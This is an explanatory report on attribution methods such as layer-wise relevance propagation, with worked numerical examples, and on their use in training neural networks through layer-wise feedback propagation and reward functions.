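# Training neural networks with attribution and relevance signals

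## How neural networks are trained and how their predictions are explained

Attribution-based training is a family of machine-learning methods that use explanations of a neural network's predictions to train a network. These explanations are scores, called attributions, that measure how much an input, a neuron or a weight contributed to one particular output. Attribution methods were first used to inspect trained networks, whose workings are hard to understand from millions of numbers. Some researchers now use the scores in training to stop a network from relying on misleading inputs, to reduce the number of active connections, or to train networks that the standard calculus-based method cannot handle directly.

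### From inputs to a loss

A neural network is a function made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation (output number) of neuron i is a_i, and the weight on its connection to neuron j in the next layer is w_ij. The connection contributes z_ij = w_ij a_i to neuron j, and these contributions add up to neuron j's pre-activation, z_j. *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation and treats a neuron's bias, a constant added to its sum, as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

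The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without any nonlinear function like this, a network's output would be just a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had.

Training starts from examples with known answers. A loss function L turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into one number, often the squared difference, and the aim is to make that number small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its own derivative:

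w_ij (new) = w_ij − η · dL/dw_ij

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, a program averages the derivatives over a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this many times.

### Credit assignment and backpropagation

A network's output depends on all its weights, so a bad output does not show which weights caused it. Finding them is the credit assignment problem. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, explains the problem with a game of chess, asking which moves won or lost the game, and then asks the same question about neurons and finally single parameters. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) distinguishes temporal credit assignment, across steps, from structural credit assignment, along the paths inside a model. The chess example is temporal, and the neuron example is structural. The structural problem also arises in brains. Lillicrap,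 Santoro and colleagues point out in *Backpropagation and the brain* that it is hard to determine how changing one synapse affects behaviour when many layers lie in between.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in a network, using one forward pass and one backward pass. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure for networks of neuron-like units. Estimating the derivatives by changing each weight slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the loss changes would require one run per weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights.

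The forward pass computes and stores all the activations. The backward pass then gives each neuron an error signal, δ_j = dL/dz_j, starting at the output. For a neuron further back, the algorithm collects the error signals of the neurons it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the total by the slope of the neuron's own activation function. The derivative for a weight follows at once:

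dL/dw_ij = δ_j · a_i

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarizes this as "gradient = error × input". The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an example that gives a neuron a negative pre-activation does not change the weights leading into that neuron.

Nearly all large-scale training still works this way. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, note that the core ideas of the simple layered network are all present in current frontier models. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed the field and found that network designs have diversified greatly but training methods have not, and that the largest demonstrated systems rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware. Mainstream chips suit the large, dense batches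 of arithmetic that backpropagation needs, and they run sparse local updates less efficiently. Any training rule built on attributions therefore has to compete with backpropagation on hardware that is better suited to backpropagation.

### A worked network

A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output is small enough to check by hand. It has no biases. The inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the forward pass runs as follows:

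- z1 = 1·x1 + 0.5·x2 = 2, so the first hidden neuron has activation h1 = 2
- z2 = −1·x1 + 1·x2 = 1, so the second has activation h2 = 1
- o = 1·h1 − 0.5·h2 = 1.5

The target is 2 and the loss is ½(o − 2)², which comes to 0.125. Its derivative with respect to the output is o − 2 = −0.5. The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the loss.

In the backward pass, the first hidden neuron receives the error signal −0.5 · 1 = −0.5, and the second receives −0.5 · (−0.5) = 0.25. Both pre-activations are positive, so both slopes are 1 and the signals pass through unchanged. Multiplying the error signal at the output end of each connection by the activation at its input end gives all six derivatives. The last column shows the weights after one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1.

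| Connection | Weight | Error signal × activation | Gradient | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | −0.5 × 1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | −0.5 × 2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 | −1.025 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| h1 to output | 1 | −0.5 × 2 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| h2 to output | −0.5 | −0.5 × 1 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

We can check any entry with the slow method. For example, raising the weight from h1 to the output from 1 to 1.01 moves the output to 1.52 and lowers the loss to 0.1152, a drop of 0.0098, close to the predicted 0.01. With all six weights updated, the output is about 2.08, slightly above the target, and the loss has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.003.

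### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a result would change if an input changed slightly, but an explanation usually needs to show how much each input contributed to the result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with two investments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so an extra dollar would add more in the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first.

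Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, as described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output, so only contributions can be shares of a total. The two can disagree completely. For the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), the output is 1 and all of it comes from the cosine term, yet to first order the output is sensitive only to X1.

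In this report, an attribution method gives each feature of an input a number that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for the class "dog". For an image, these numbers can be coloured and laid out in the image's shape to form a heatmap. In the convention that Ancona and colleagues describe, red marks pixels that raised the chosen output and blue marks pixels that lowered it. Many methods also score the neurons between input and output, and some score individual connections, so they can be used to change the network's weights.

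The simplest way to turn sensitivities into contributions is to multiply each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input, a method called gradient times input. For the two investments, it gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) distinguishes these derivatives from the ones used in training. Explanation methods differentiate an output with respect to the inputs, while gradient descent differentiates the loss with respect to the weights.

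An input can have an attribution of zero and still feed the weights that gradient descent changes most, as x2 does in the worked network. The output's derivative is 1.5 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2, so gradient times input attributes the entire output of 1.5 to x1 and nothing to x2. x2 adds 1 to the output through the first hidden neuron and subtracts 1 through the second, so its effects cancel. But the loss gradients on the two weights leaving x2 are −1.0 and 0.5, each twice the corresponding gradient for x1.

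### Faithfulness

Occlusion, another natural method, gives a different answer. It replaces one input with zero, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. Removing x1 lowers the output from 1.5 to 0, so its contribution is 1.5. Removing x2 lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, so its contribution is 0.5, whereas gradient times input gave it zero. The methods disagree about x2 because of the ReLU. Without x2, the second hidden neuron has a pre-activation of −1 and switches off, which removes its negative effect on the output. The gradient misses this change because it is computed at the original input, where the neuron is still active. The occlusion scores also add up to 2, which is more than the original output of 1.5.

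Both calculations are correct, but they compare the actual input with different alternatives, one a tiny step away and the other with a whole feature missing. A method's scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it makes. Zero is often used to represent a missing feature, but gradient times input always gives a zero-valued input a score of zero, even when the zero is informative. Plain derivatives can also miss an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a 2017 paper on the properties an attribution should have, considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, even though the input raised the function to 1.

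Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually drives the network's output. It is hard to measure because the right answer is normally unknown. If a heatmap for "dog" highlights the grass, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be using the grass. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer heatmaps that match their expectations, which penalises a method for accurately explaining a network that works in an unexpected way.

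One common test deletes pixels in the order of their scores, which should change the output quickly if the ranking is faithful. Ancona and colleagues ran this test on a network classifying a handwritten zero, comparing occlusion with integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a path from a blank image to the real one. The occlusion ranking had the larger effect for roughly the first 20 pixels and integrated gradients had the larger effect after that, so which ranking did better depended on how many pixels were removed. They also proved that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied, including occlusion and gradient times input, can give scores that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features. This is because a single score per feature cannot represent effects that arise only when features are combined.

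The alternative is to build a task whose correct explanation is known in advance. The geoscience study made images containing square and circular frames and trained a network to tell which kind covered more area, so every pixel in a square counts +1 and every pixel in a circle −1. No explanation method was best for all purposes, and several could not separate positive from negative contributions. The test still assumes that the trained network solves the task in the expected way, but it may have found another way.

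### Four ways into training

Attributions are therefore estimates, and methods that train on them take on whatever errors the estimates contain. They can enter training in four ways:

- As the update: the attribution itself sets the direction and size of each weight's change, as in layer-wise feedback propagation, where Weber and colleagues share out a reward backward through the network by the rules of an explanation method called layer-wise relevance propagation.
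- As a mask or scale: ordinary gradient training continues, and the attributions determine which activations or gradients to suppress and which to strengthen.
- As a penalty: the loss gains a term that grows when attribution falls on inputs the network ought to ignore.
- As a divided reward: attributions split one score for a whole game or a whole written answer among the moves or words that produced it.

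*IMPACTX* (2025), a paper on improving models with explanations, repeats an earlier scheme that instead sorts methods by what they alter: the training data, the intermediate features, the loss or the gradient. Masks and scales alter the features and the gradient, and penalties alter the loss. Altering the training data changes the examples but not the learning rule. The scheme has no category for dividing a reward over time. It also puts all relevance-based changes to the gradient in one category, whereas Weber and colleagues distinguish between them. They write that earlier methods used explanations as extra guidance for gradient training, while theirs computes no gradient.

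With updates, masks and penalties, training changes the same network that the attribution method explains. Dividing a reward normally involves two networks. The attribution method explains one that predicts the reward, and the resulting shares of the reward are used to train a different model, or a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

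## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs by working backward one layer at a time, scoring every neuron and connection along the way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to explain trained image classifiers. They wanted a score for each pixel, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it, with the scores adding up to the classifier's output.

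### Passing relevance backward

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, which supplies every activation a_i and every contribution z_ij. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. Each neuron j then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_ij = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A neuron that feeds several others adds up what comes back from them:

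R_i = Σ_j R_ij

These two steps repeat until the relevance reaches the inputs. A classifier has one output per class, so the user chooses a class to explain and starts from that output alone.

The worked network from the previous section has an output of 1.5, so 1.5 is the relevance to divide.

| Connection | Contribution z_ij | Share z_ij / z_j | Relevance R_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to output | 2 | 4/3 | 2 |
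| h2 to output | −0.5 | −1/3 | −0.5 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| x2 to h2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The hidden neurons have relevances 2 and −0.5. The input x1 receives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and x2 receives 1 − 1 = 0. The connection from x1 to h2 has a negative contribution but positive relevance, because x1 weakens a neuron that lowers the output. As with gradient times input, x2 scores zero because its two paths cancel, but its connections have relevances of 1 and −1.

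### Conservation and biases

The relevances add up to 1.5 in the hidden layer and again at the inputs. This property, called conservation, holds because the shares z_ij / z_j of each neuron sum to 1. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, including conservation, rather than by a single formula, so many different rules qualify.

Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. As a counterexample, Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the worked network, it would give h1 a relevance of 1.2 and h2 a relevance of 0.3. These scores sum to the output, but h2 lowered the output and should not have a positive score. Under this rule, every input gets the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

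A neuron's pre-activation z_j includes its bias b_j, so the bias receives a share b_j/z_j of the relevance and the inputs' shares sum to 1 − b_j/z_j. If the output neuron had a bias of 0.5, the output would be 2, the input relevances would still be 1.5 and 0, and the bias would receive the remaining 0.5. With a bias of −0.5, the output would be 1 and the input relevances would sum to 0.5 more than the output. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a later version of the rules that leaves the bias out of the denominator. This spreads the bias's share over the inputs, so their relevances again sum to the output.

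### The link to gradient times input

In a ReLU network the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. Write g_j for the derivative of the output f with respect to the activation a_j. The claim is that R_j = a_j · g_j for every neuron, and the proof works backward from the output:

1. At the output neuron, R = f, and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.
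2. Suppose it holds for every neuron in some layer. An active ReLU neuron has a_j = z_j, so R_j / z_j = g_j. An inactive one has a_j = 0, so its relevance is zero and it sends nothing back.
3. For a neuron i one layer below, R_i = Σ_j (w_ij a_i / z_j) R_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij g_j, where the last sum runs over the active neurons only. By the chain rule that sum is g_i, so R_i = a_i · g_i.

The identity still holds with nonzero biases, provided that z_j includes them, but relevance is no longer conserved. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation but multiplies the relevance passing through each neuron by z_j / (z_j − b_j), which breaks the identity. With an output bias of 0.5, for example, x1 would then get 2, while gradient times input still gives it 1.5.

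On a plain ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, but the two differ for other activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), for example, flattens out for large inputs, and its slope at z_j = 3 is only about 0.01. Gradient times input uses this slope, while relevance propagation uses the activation divided by the pre-activation, which is 0.995/3, or about 0.33. That is the average slope between 0 and 3, so the neuron keeps its relevance even where the derivative almost vanishes. The rule needs no derivative, and Bach and colleagues point out that it works even for activation functions with jumps, which becomes useful once a reward replaces the output.

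### The ε, γ and αβ rules

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 1 and −0.99 leave a pre-activation of 0.01, so a neuron with relevance 1 would send back 100 and −99. In a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, such a neuron's relevance shrinks along with its pre-activation, but a different rule in a higher layer removes that protection. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

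R_ij = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, mostly from weakly activated neurons. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a pre-activation of 2 passes on 80% of its relevance, while one with a pre-activation of 0.1 passes on 17%. The result is gradient times input, with smaller contributions from paths through weakly activated neurons.

The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. Writing z_ij⁺ for the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise:

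R_ij = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj⁺) · R_j

The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in a denominator. Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of a neuron's positive and negative contributions:

R_ij = (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote the same rule with the sign of β reversed, putting a plus sign before β and requiring α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions and gives the z⁺-rule. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

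The choice of rule changes the answer even in the worked network:

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| γ = 1 | 1.71 | −0.21 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The common setting α = 2, β = 1 does not conserve relevance here, because it does so only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. h1 has no negative contributions, so nothing is subtracted and it passes on twice its relevance. The inputs end up with 4.5 in total, three times the output.

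Tests have not settled which rule is best. Binder and colleagues (2016) replaced pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measured the area under the falling curve of the classifier's score, so lower numbers are better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ε-rule with ε = 0.01 scored 37.1 and the αβ-rule with β = 1 scored 56.1. On two larger image sets, the ε-rule with ε = 1 did best and the z⁺-rule did worst. However, in *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned α and β separately for each layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and got maps that were much more stable under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity score of 0.27 compared with 1.16 under the basic rule. That comparison is biased towards the αβ-rule, because they tuned it on the same measures that they report.

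People often use different rules at different depths of the network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule in the fully connected layer nearest the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far rest on intuition about fair shares. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive them from calculus. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line formula, with one term per input. If the function is zero at that point, called a root, the terms add up to approximately the output and can serve as attributions:

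R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at the root x̃

Bach and colleagues considered doing this for the whole network at once but found it hard to choose the root. A search near the original image can find a root that looks identical to it, so the difference between them doesn't explain the prediction. A straight line toward an image of another class tends to pass through images unlike any natural photograph.

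*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces the single large expansion with many small ones, one per neuron, each simple enough to solve by hand. The output neuron of the worked network computes h1 − 0.5·h2 at the point (2, 1). Expanding at the root (0, 0) gives relevances of 2 and −0.5, as the basic rule does. Another root is (0.5, 1), which lowers only h1, the neuron with the positive contribution. Expanding there gives 1.5 and 0, as the z⁺-rule does. The two rules therefore compare the actual activations with different roots. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive the ε-rule in the same way from the all-zero point.

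The weak point in the deep Taylor decomposition derivation is its assumption that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, when that factor really depends on the rest of the network. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the derivation also justifies only the z⁺ case of the αβ-rule. *Playing the Network Backward* covers the general case by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes through positive and negative weights. It proves that the αβ-rule emerges from a particular equilibrium of that game in ReLU networks, but notes that other games are possible. The proof explains what the rule computes, but experiments are needed to test whether the result matches what drives the output.

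### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Two related methods use an explicit reference input for comparison. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) runs the network on both the reference and the real input, then distributes the difference between the two outputs backward, layer by layer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the real input, then multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. In the worked network, if the reference is all zeros, both methods give x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of 0, the same as LRP's basic rule. If the reference keeps x1 at 1 and sets only x2 to zero, both give x2 a score of 0.5, the same as occlusion. So the zero for x2 depends partly on the reference. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object to integrated gradients because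 the reference can greatly affect the quality of the explanation and can't be tuned without a known right answer. Integrated gradients also needs many backward passes to compute the average, while LRP needs only one.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation is a common layer that shifts and rescales each neuron's value using averages collected during training. After training, those averages are fixed, so the layer only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. The multiplication can move into the weights of a neighbouring layer and the addition into its bias without changing the network's output. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan assume that the layers have been merged in this way before they apply LRP.

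Merging layers matters because most LRP rules depend on how a calculation is divided into layers. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 1 from input A and −3 from input B, and batch normalisation then multiplies its value by −1. The neuron's value is −2 and the normalised value is 2. With separate layers, the z⁺-rule passes all the relevance back through the normalisation to A, the only positive contribution. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 3, so B receives all the relevance. Only the merged result is correct, because B raised the final value. The basic rule gives the same scores in both cases, as it must if it equals gradient times input.

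Some normalisation layers rescale by an amount that depends on the current input, so they cannot be merged into neighbouring layers. In 2016, Binder and colleagues used a Taylor expansion for one such layer, local renormalisation, which improved their CIFAR-10 score with the ε-rule from 37.1 to 35.5 (lower is better). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of the current activations. The usual solution, described by Arras and colleagues, is to treat that standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass.

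### Attention and AttnLRP

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers mix information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of the other tokens, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The layer then adds up the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. LRP's basic rule does not fit the softmax or the multiplication of one activation by another.

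Early versions of LRP for transformers treated the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance went to the values and none to the queries and keys that determined where the model attended. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also propagates relevance to the queries and keys. When two activations are multiplied, it gives each factor half of the relevance. Gradient times input would give each factor the full amount, doubling the total.

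For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input. If the softmax inputs are x_i, its outputs are s_i and the relevance arriving at output i is R_i, then the relevance of input i is:

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

This does not conserve relevance. With inputs of 2 and 0, the first softmax output is 0.88. If that output receives a relevance of 1 and the other receives none, only about 0.24 passes back. Arras and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by comparing it to a bias: a softmax produces nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs.

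They also show that a program can compute all of this as a modified gradient times input. The program leaves the forward pass unchanged and treats certain quantities as constants when it differentiates. On a small Llama model, this was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the specialised AttnLRP software. Lee and Millan Arias instead wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying, so that LRP works on new network designs without a custom version for each. In a test that compares deleting the most relevant pixels first with deleting the least relevant first, their version scored 1.77 on VGG-16, against 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

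### How faithful the explanations are

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement. A language model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and the explanation should point to the verb's subject. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in sentences where the model chose correctly. ALTI-Logit, a rival method, also divides the output score but does not trace it back through the feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately.

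| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input does no better than chance on GPT-2, so the special rules make a large difference in transformers. But AttnLRP is clearly the best method only on Llama, and it does worse than the simpler version of LRP on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models. Two of AttnLRP's developers took part in this study, which makes its weaker result on GPT-2 more credible. Like the test with squares and circles, this one assumes that the model solved the task in the expected way, but the model could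 have relied on another word that happens to agree with the verb.

*Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on a vision transformer with 565 test images. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed up to 20% of the image in order of relevance. AttnLRP had the best score, 6.43, where lower is better, followed by the γ-rule at 6.64 and the plain gradient at 8.08. An adapted αβ-rule was best at placing its relevance inside the outline of the object, scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for both AttnLRP and the γ-rule, but it was less faithful than either, with a removal score of 7.48.

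Two lines of work have improved on AttnLRP, the first by accounting for word order. Transformers receive information about each token's position, but earlier LRP rules gave this information no relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) added rules for it and tested them by perturbing texts in order of relevance. The score rose from 0.779 to 0.796 on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3. The position scores alone, without word relevance, reached 0.374 on those questions, so AttnLRP had been missing a good deal of relevant information. On images, the new rules improved every result when the test removed the least relevant parts first, but worsened half of the results when it removed the most relevant parts first.

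The other improvement replaces hand-written rules with learning. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each component of a language model. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are, and moves the rest toward their values on a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the right answer. The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how much of a model's behaviour survives when only the top-ranked components keep their values. It scored 5.6, and the next entry scored 1.95. In the researchers' own comparison, it significantly outperformed every baseline, including AttnLRP.

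This is good evidence that propagation rules miss components that matter. But a learned mask gives one ranking for a whole task, after many training steps on pairs of examples, whereas LRP gives new scores for every input in a single backward pass. A training algorithm needs this to adjust the weights after each batch.

### Whether the scores depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues argued in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that many methods that modify the backward pass, including several versions of LRP, produce explanations that hardly depend on the layers nearest the output. Those layers decide between the classes, so an explanation that ignores them cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

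Under the z⁺-rule, every share is positive, and passing relevance through several layers can remove most of the effect of where it started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, it divides 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Starting on the second neuron gives almost the same result after three layers. Negative shares can prevent this. If the shares are 2 and −1, the difference between the two neurons' relevance triples at each layer.

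One way to test for the problem is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and see whether the heatmap changes. *Playing the Network Backward* ran this test too. On the vision transformer, maps from the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after all the layers were randomized, the highest of any method tested. For the ε-rule on VGG-16, the correlation was 0.34. Neither rule uses only positive shares, so the averaging effect cannot be the whole explanation. Relevance also includes the input as a factor, which makes some resemblance likely whatever the weights are.

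Defenders of LRP have questioned the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in 2023 that neurons with large activations tend to contribute strongly to the output even after the layers above them are randomized, so a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily. In 2025, Binder and colleagues added a mathematical reason for the stability, which is that the possible range of αβ scores does not depend on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients grows with them. They present this as a form of robustness, and it explains why the scores do not explode or vanish when the weights change. It does not show that the scores reflect what the later layers compute.

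*Playing the Network Backward* offers a third reply. It measures the routes that relevance takes through the network as well as the final heatmap, and finds that the routes change sharply as soon as the first layer is randomized. The backward calculation contains information about the later layers, but adding up the routes into one score per pixel removes it. The paper accepts that the heatmaps themselves still fail the test. Training methods use the summed scores rather than the routes, so the objection still applies to them.

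## How relevance becomes a weight update

Layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) runs the backward pass of relevance propagation with a reward in place of the network's output, then uses each connection's share of the reward to update its weight. Connections that contributed positively to the reward get stronger, and those that contributed negatively get weaker. *Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for image classifiers, and Weber and colleagues published a heavily revised journal version in 2025.

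### The algorithm

For one training example, LFP has four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The network computes its outputs as usual and stores every activation a_i and pre-activation z_j.
2. **Initial reward.** A reward function compares each output o_c with the right answer and gives that output neuron a reward r_c.
3. **Backward pass.** The reward travels backward by LRP's basic rule, with r in place of R: r_ij = (z_ij / z_j) · r_j and r_i = Σ_j r_ij.
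4. **Update.** Each weight changes according to the local reward of the neuron it leads into:

d_ij = (|w_ij| · a_i / z_j) · r_j

w_ij (new) = w_ij + η · d_ij

The sign before η is a plus because LFP increases a reward, while gradient descent reduces a loss. LRP normally explains one class at a time, but LFP propagates rewards from all the outputs in the same backward pass. If a hidden neuron receives 0.6 for supporting the right class and −0.4 for supporting a wrong one, its local reward is the sum, 0.2.

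### Why the weight's absolute value appears

The reward for a connection is r_ij = (w_ij a_i / z_j) · r_j. The update is the same expression with |w_ij| in place of w_ij, which equals r_ij times the sign of the weight.

A positive r_ij means that the connection's current effect is useful, so the weight should move away from zero, up if it is positive and down if it is negative. If the algorithm added r_ij without the weight's sign, a useful negative weight would move toward zero and its effect would weaken. With the sign included, the size of any weight changes by η · r_ij, provided that the step doesn't carry the weight past zero.

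This also makes each step proportional to the weight's size. Other things being equal, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. A harmful connection therefore shrinks in smaller and smaller steps as it approaches zero, and a weight of exactly zero never moves. Biases follow the same formula, so LFP can't train biases that start at zero, which is a common choice.

### From an outcome to an output

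LFP needs a reward for each output neuron, whereas people usually attach a reward to an outcome, such as 1 for a correct classification and −1 for a wrong one. A positive reward increases the output's magnitude, so it pushes an output of 3 higher and an output of −3 lower. The reward must therefore have the same sign as the output to raise it and the opposite sign to lower it.

In an early experiment, Weber and colleagues trained a small network to tell negative numbers from positive ones. They rewarded only the output for the right class, with 1 if the network classified the number correctly and −1 if it did not. This gave a usable training signal, but it can change the score in the wrong direction. For example, if the right class scores 2 and the wrong class scores 3, the reward of −1 lowers the right class's score when it should raise it.

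Training in that experiment also became unstable unless the learning rate fell, so the researchers cut it to a tenth of its value every 40 steps. The instability arises because the total reward is conserved across layers. A reward of 1 at the output arrives as a total of 1 at every layer, so a network that already gives the right answer keeps changing as much as before. If the reward grows as performance improves, the changes get larger. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate can deal with this, but Weber and colleagues mostly use a reward that shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes right.

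### Reward functions

The table compares four reward functions for classification. The label y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The sigmoid function σ, 1/(1 + e^−o), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The softmax probability p_c is the network's estimated probability of class c. The last two columns give the reward for the right class when its output is 1.5 and when it is 4, with one other class whose output is 0.5.

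| Reward | Formula | Output 1.5 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 or −1, right class only | 1 | 1 |
| Sign and sigmoid | sign(o_c) · (1 − σ(o_c)) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Output and sigmoid | o_c · (y_c − σ(o_c)) | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Output and softmax | o_c · (y_c − p_c) | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Only the right-or-wrong reward stays the same as the output grows. It doesn't need a differentiable loss, so in principle a person could provide it by pressing a button. In the 2025 version, Weber and colleagues tested another reward that does not shrink, on two clusters of points in a plane. The network learned to separate the clusters at a learning rate of 0.0003, but training was unstable and depended heavily on settings like this one. With a reward that does shrink, the network reached 100% accuracy at more than one learning rate.

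The sign-and-sigmoid reward has no y_c because it comes from a test in which the only aim was to raise the output of a single neuron. It gets the direction right for both negative and positive outputs. But the backward pass divides the reward by the output, which makes the result too large when the output is near zero. For an output of 0.01, a reward of about 0.5 becomes about 50.

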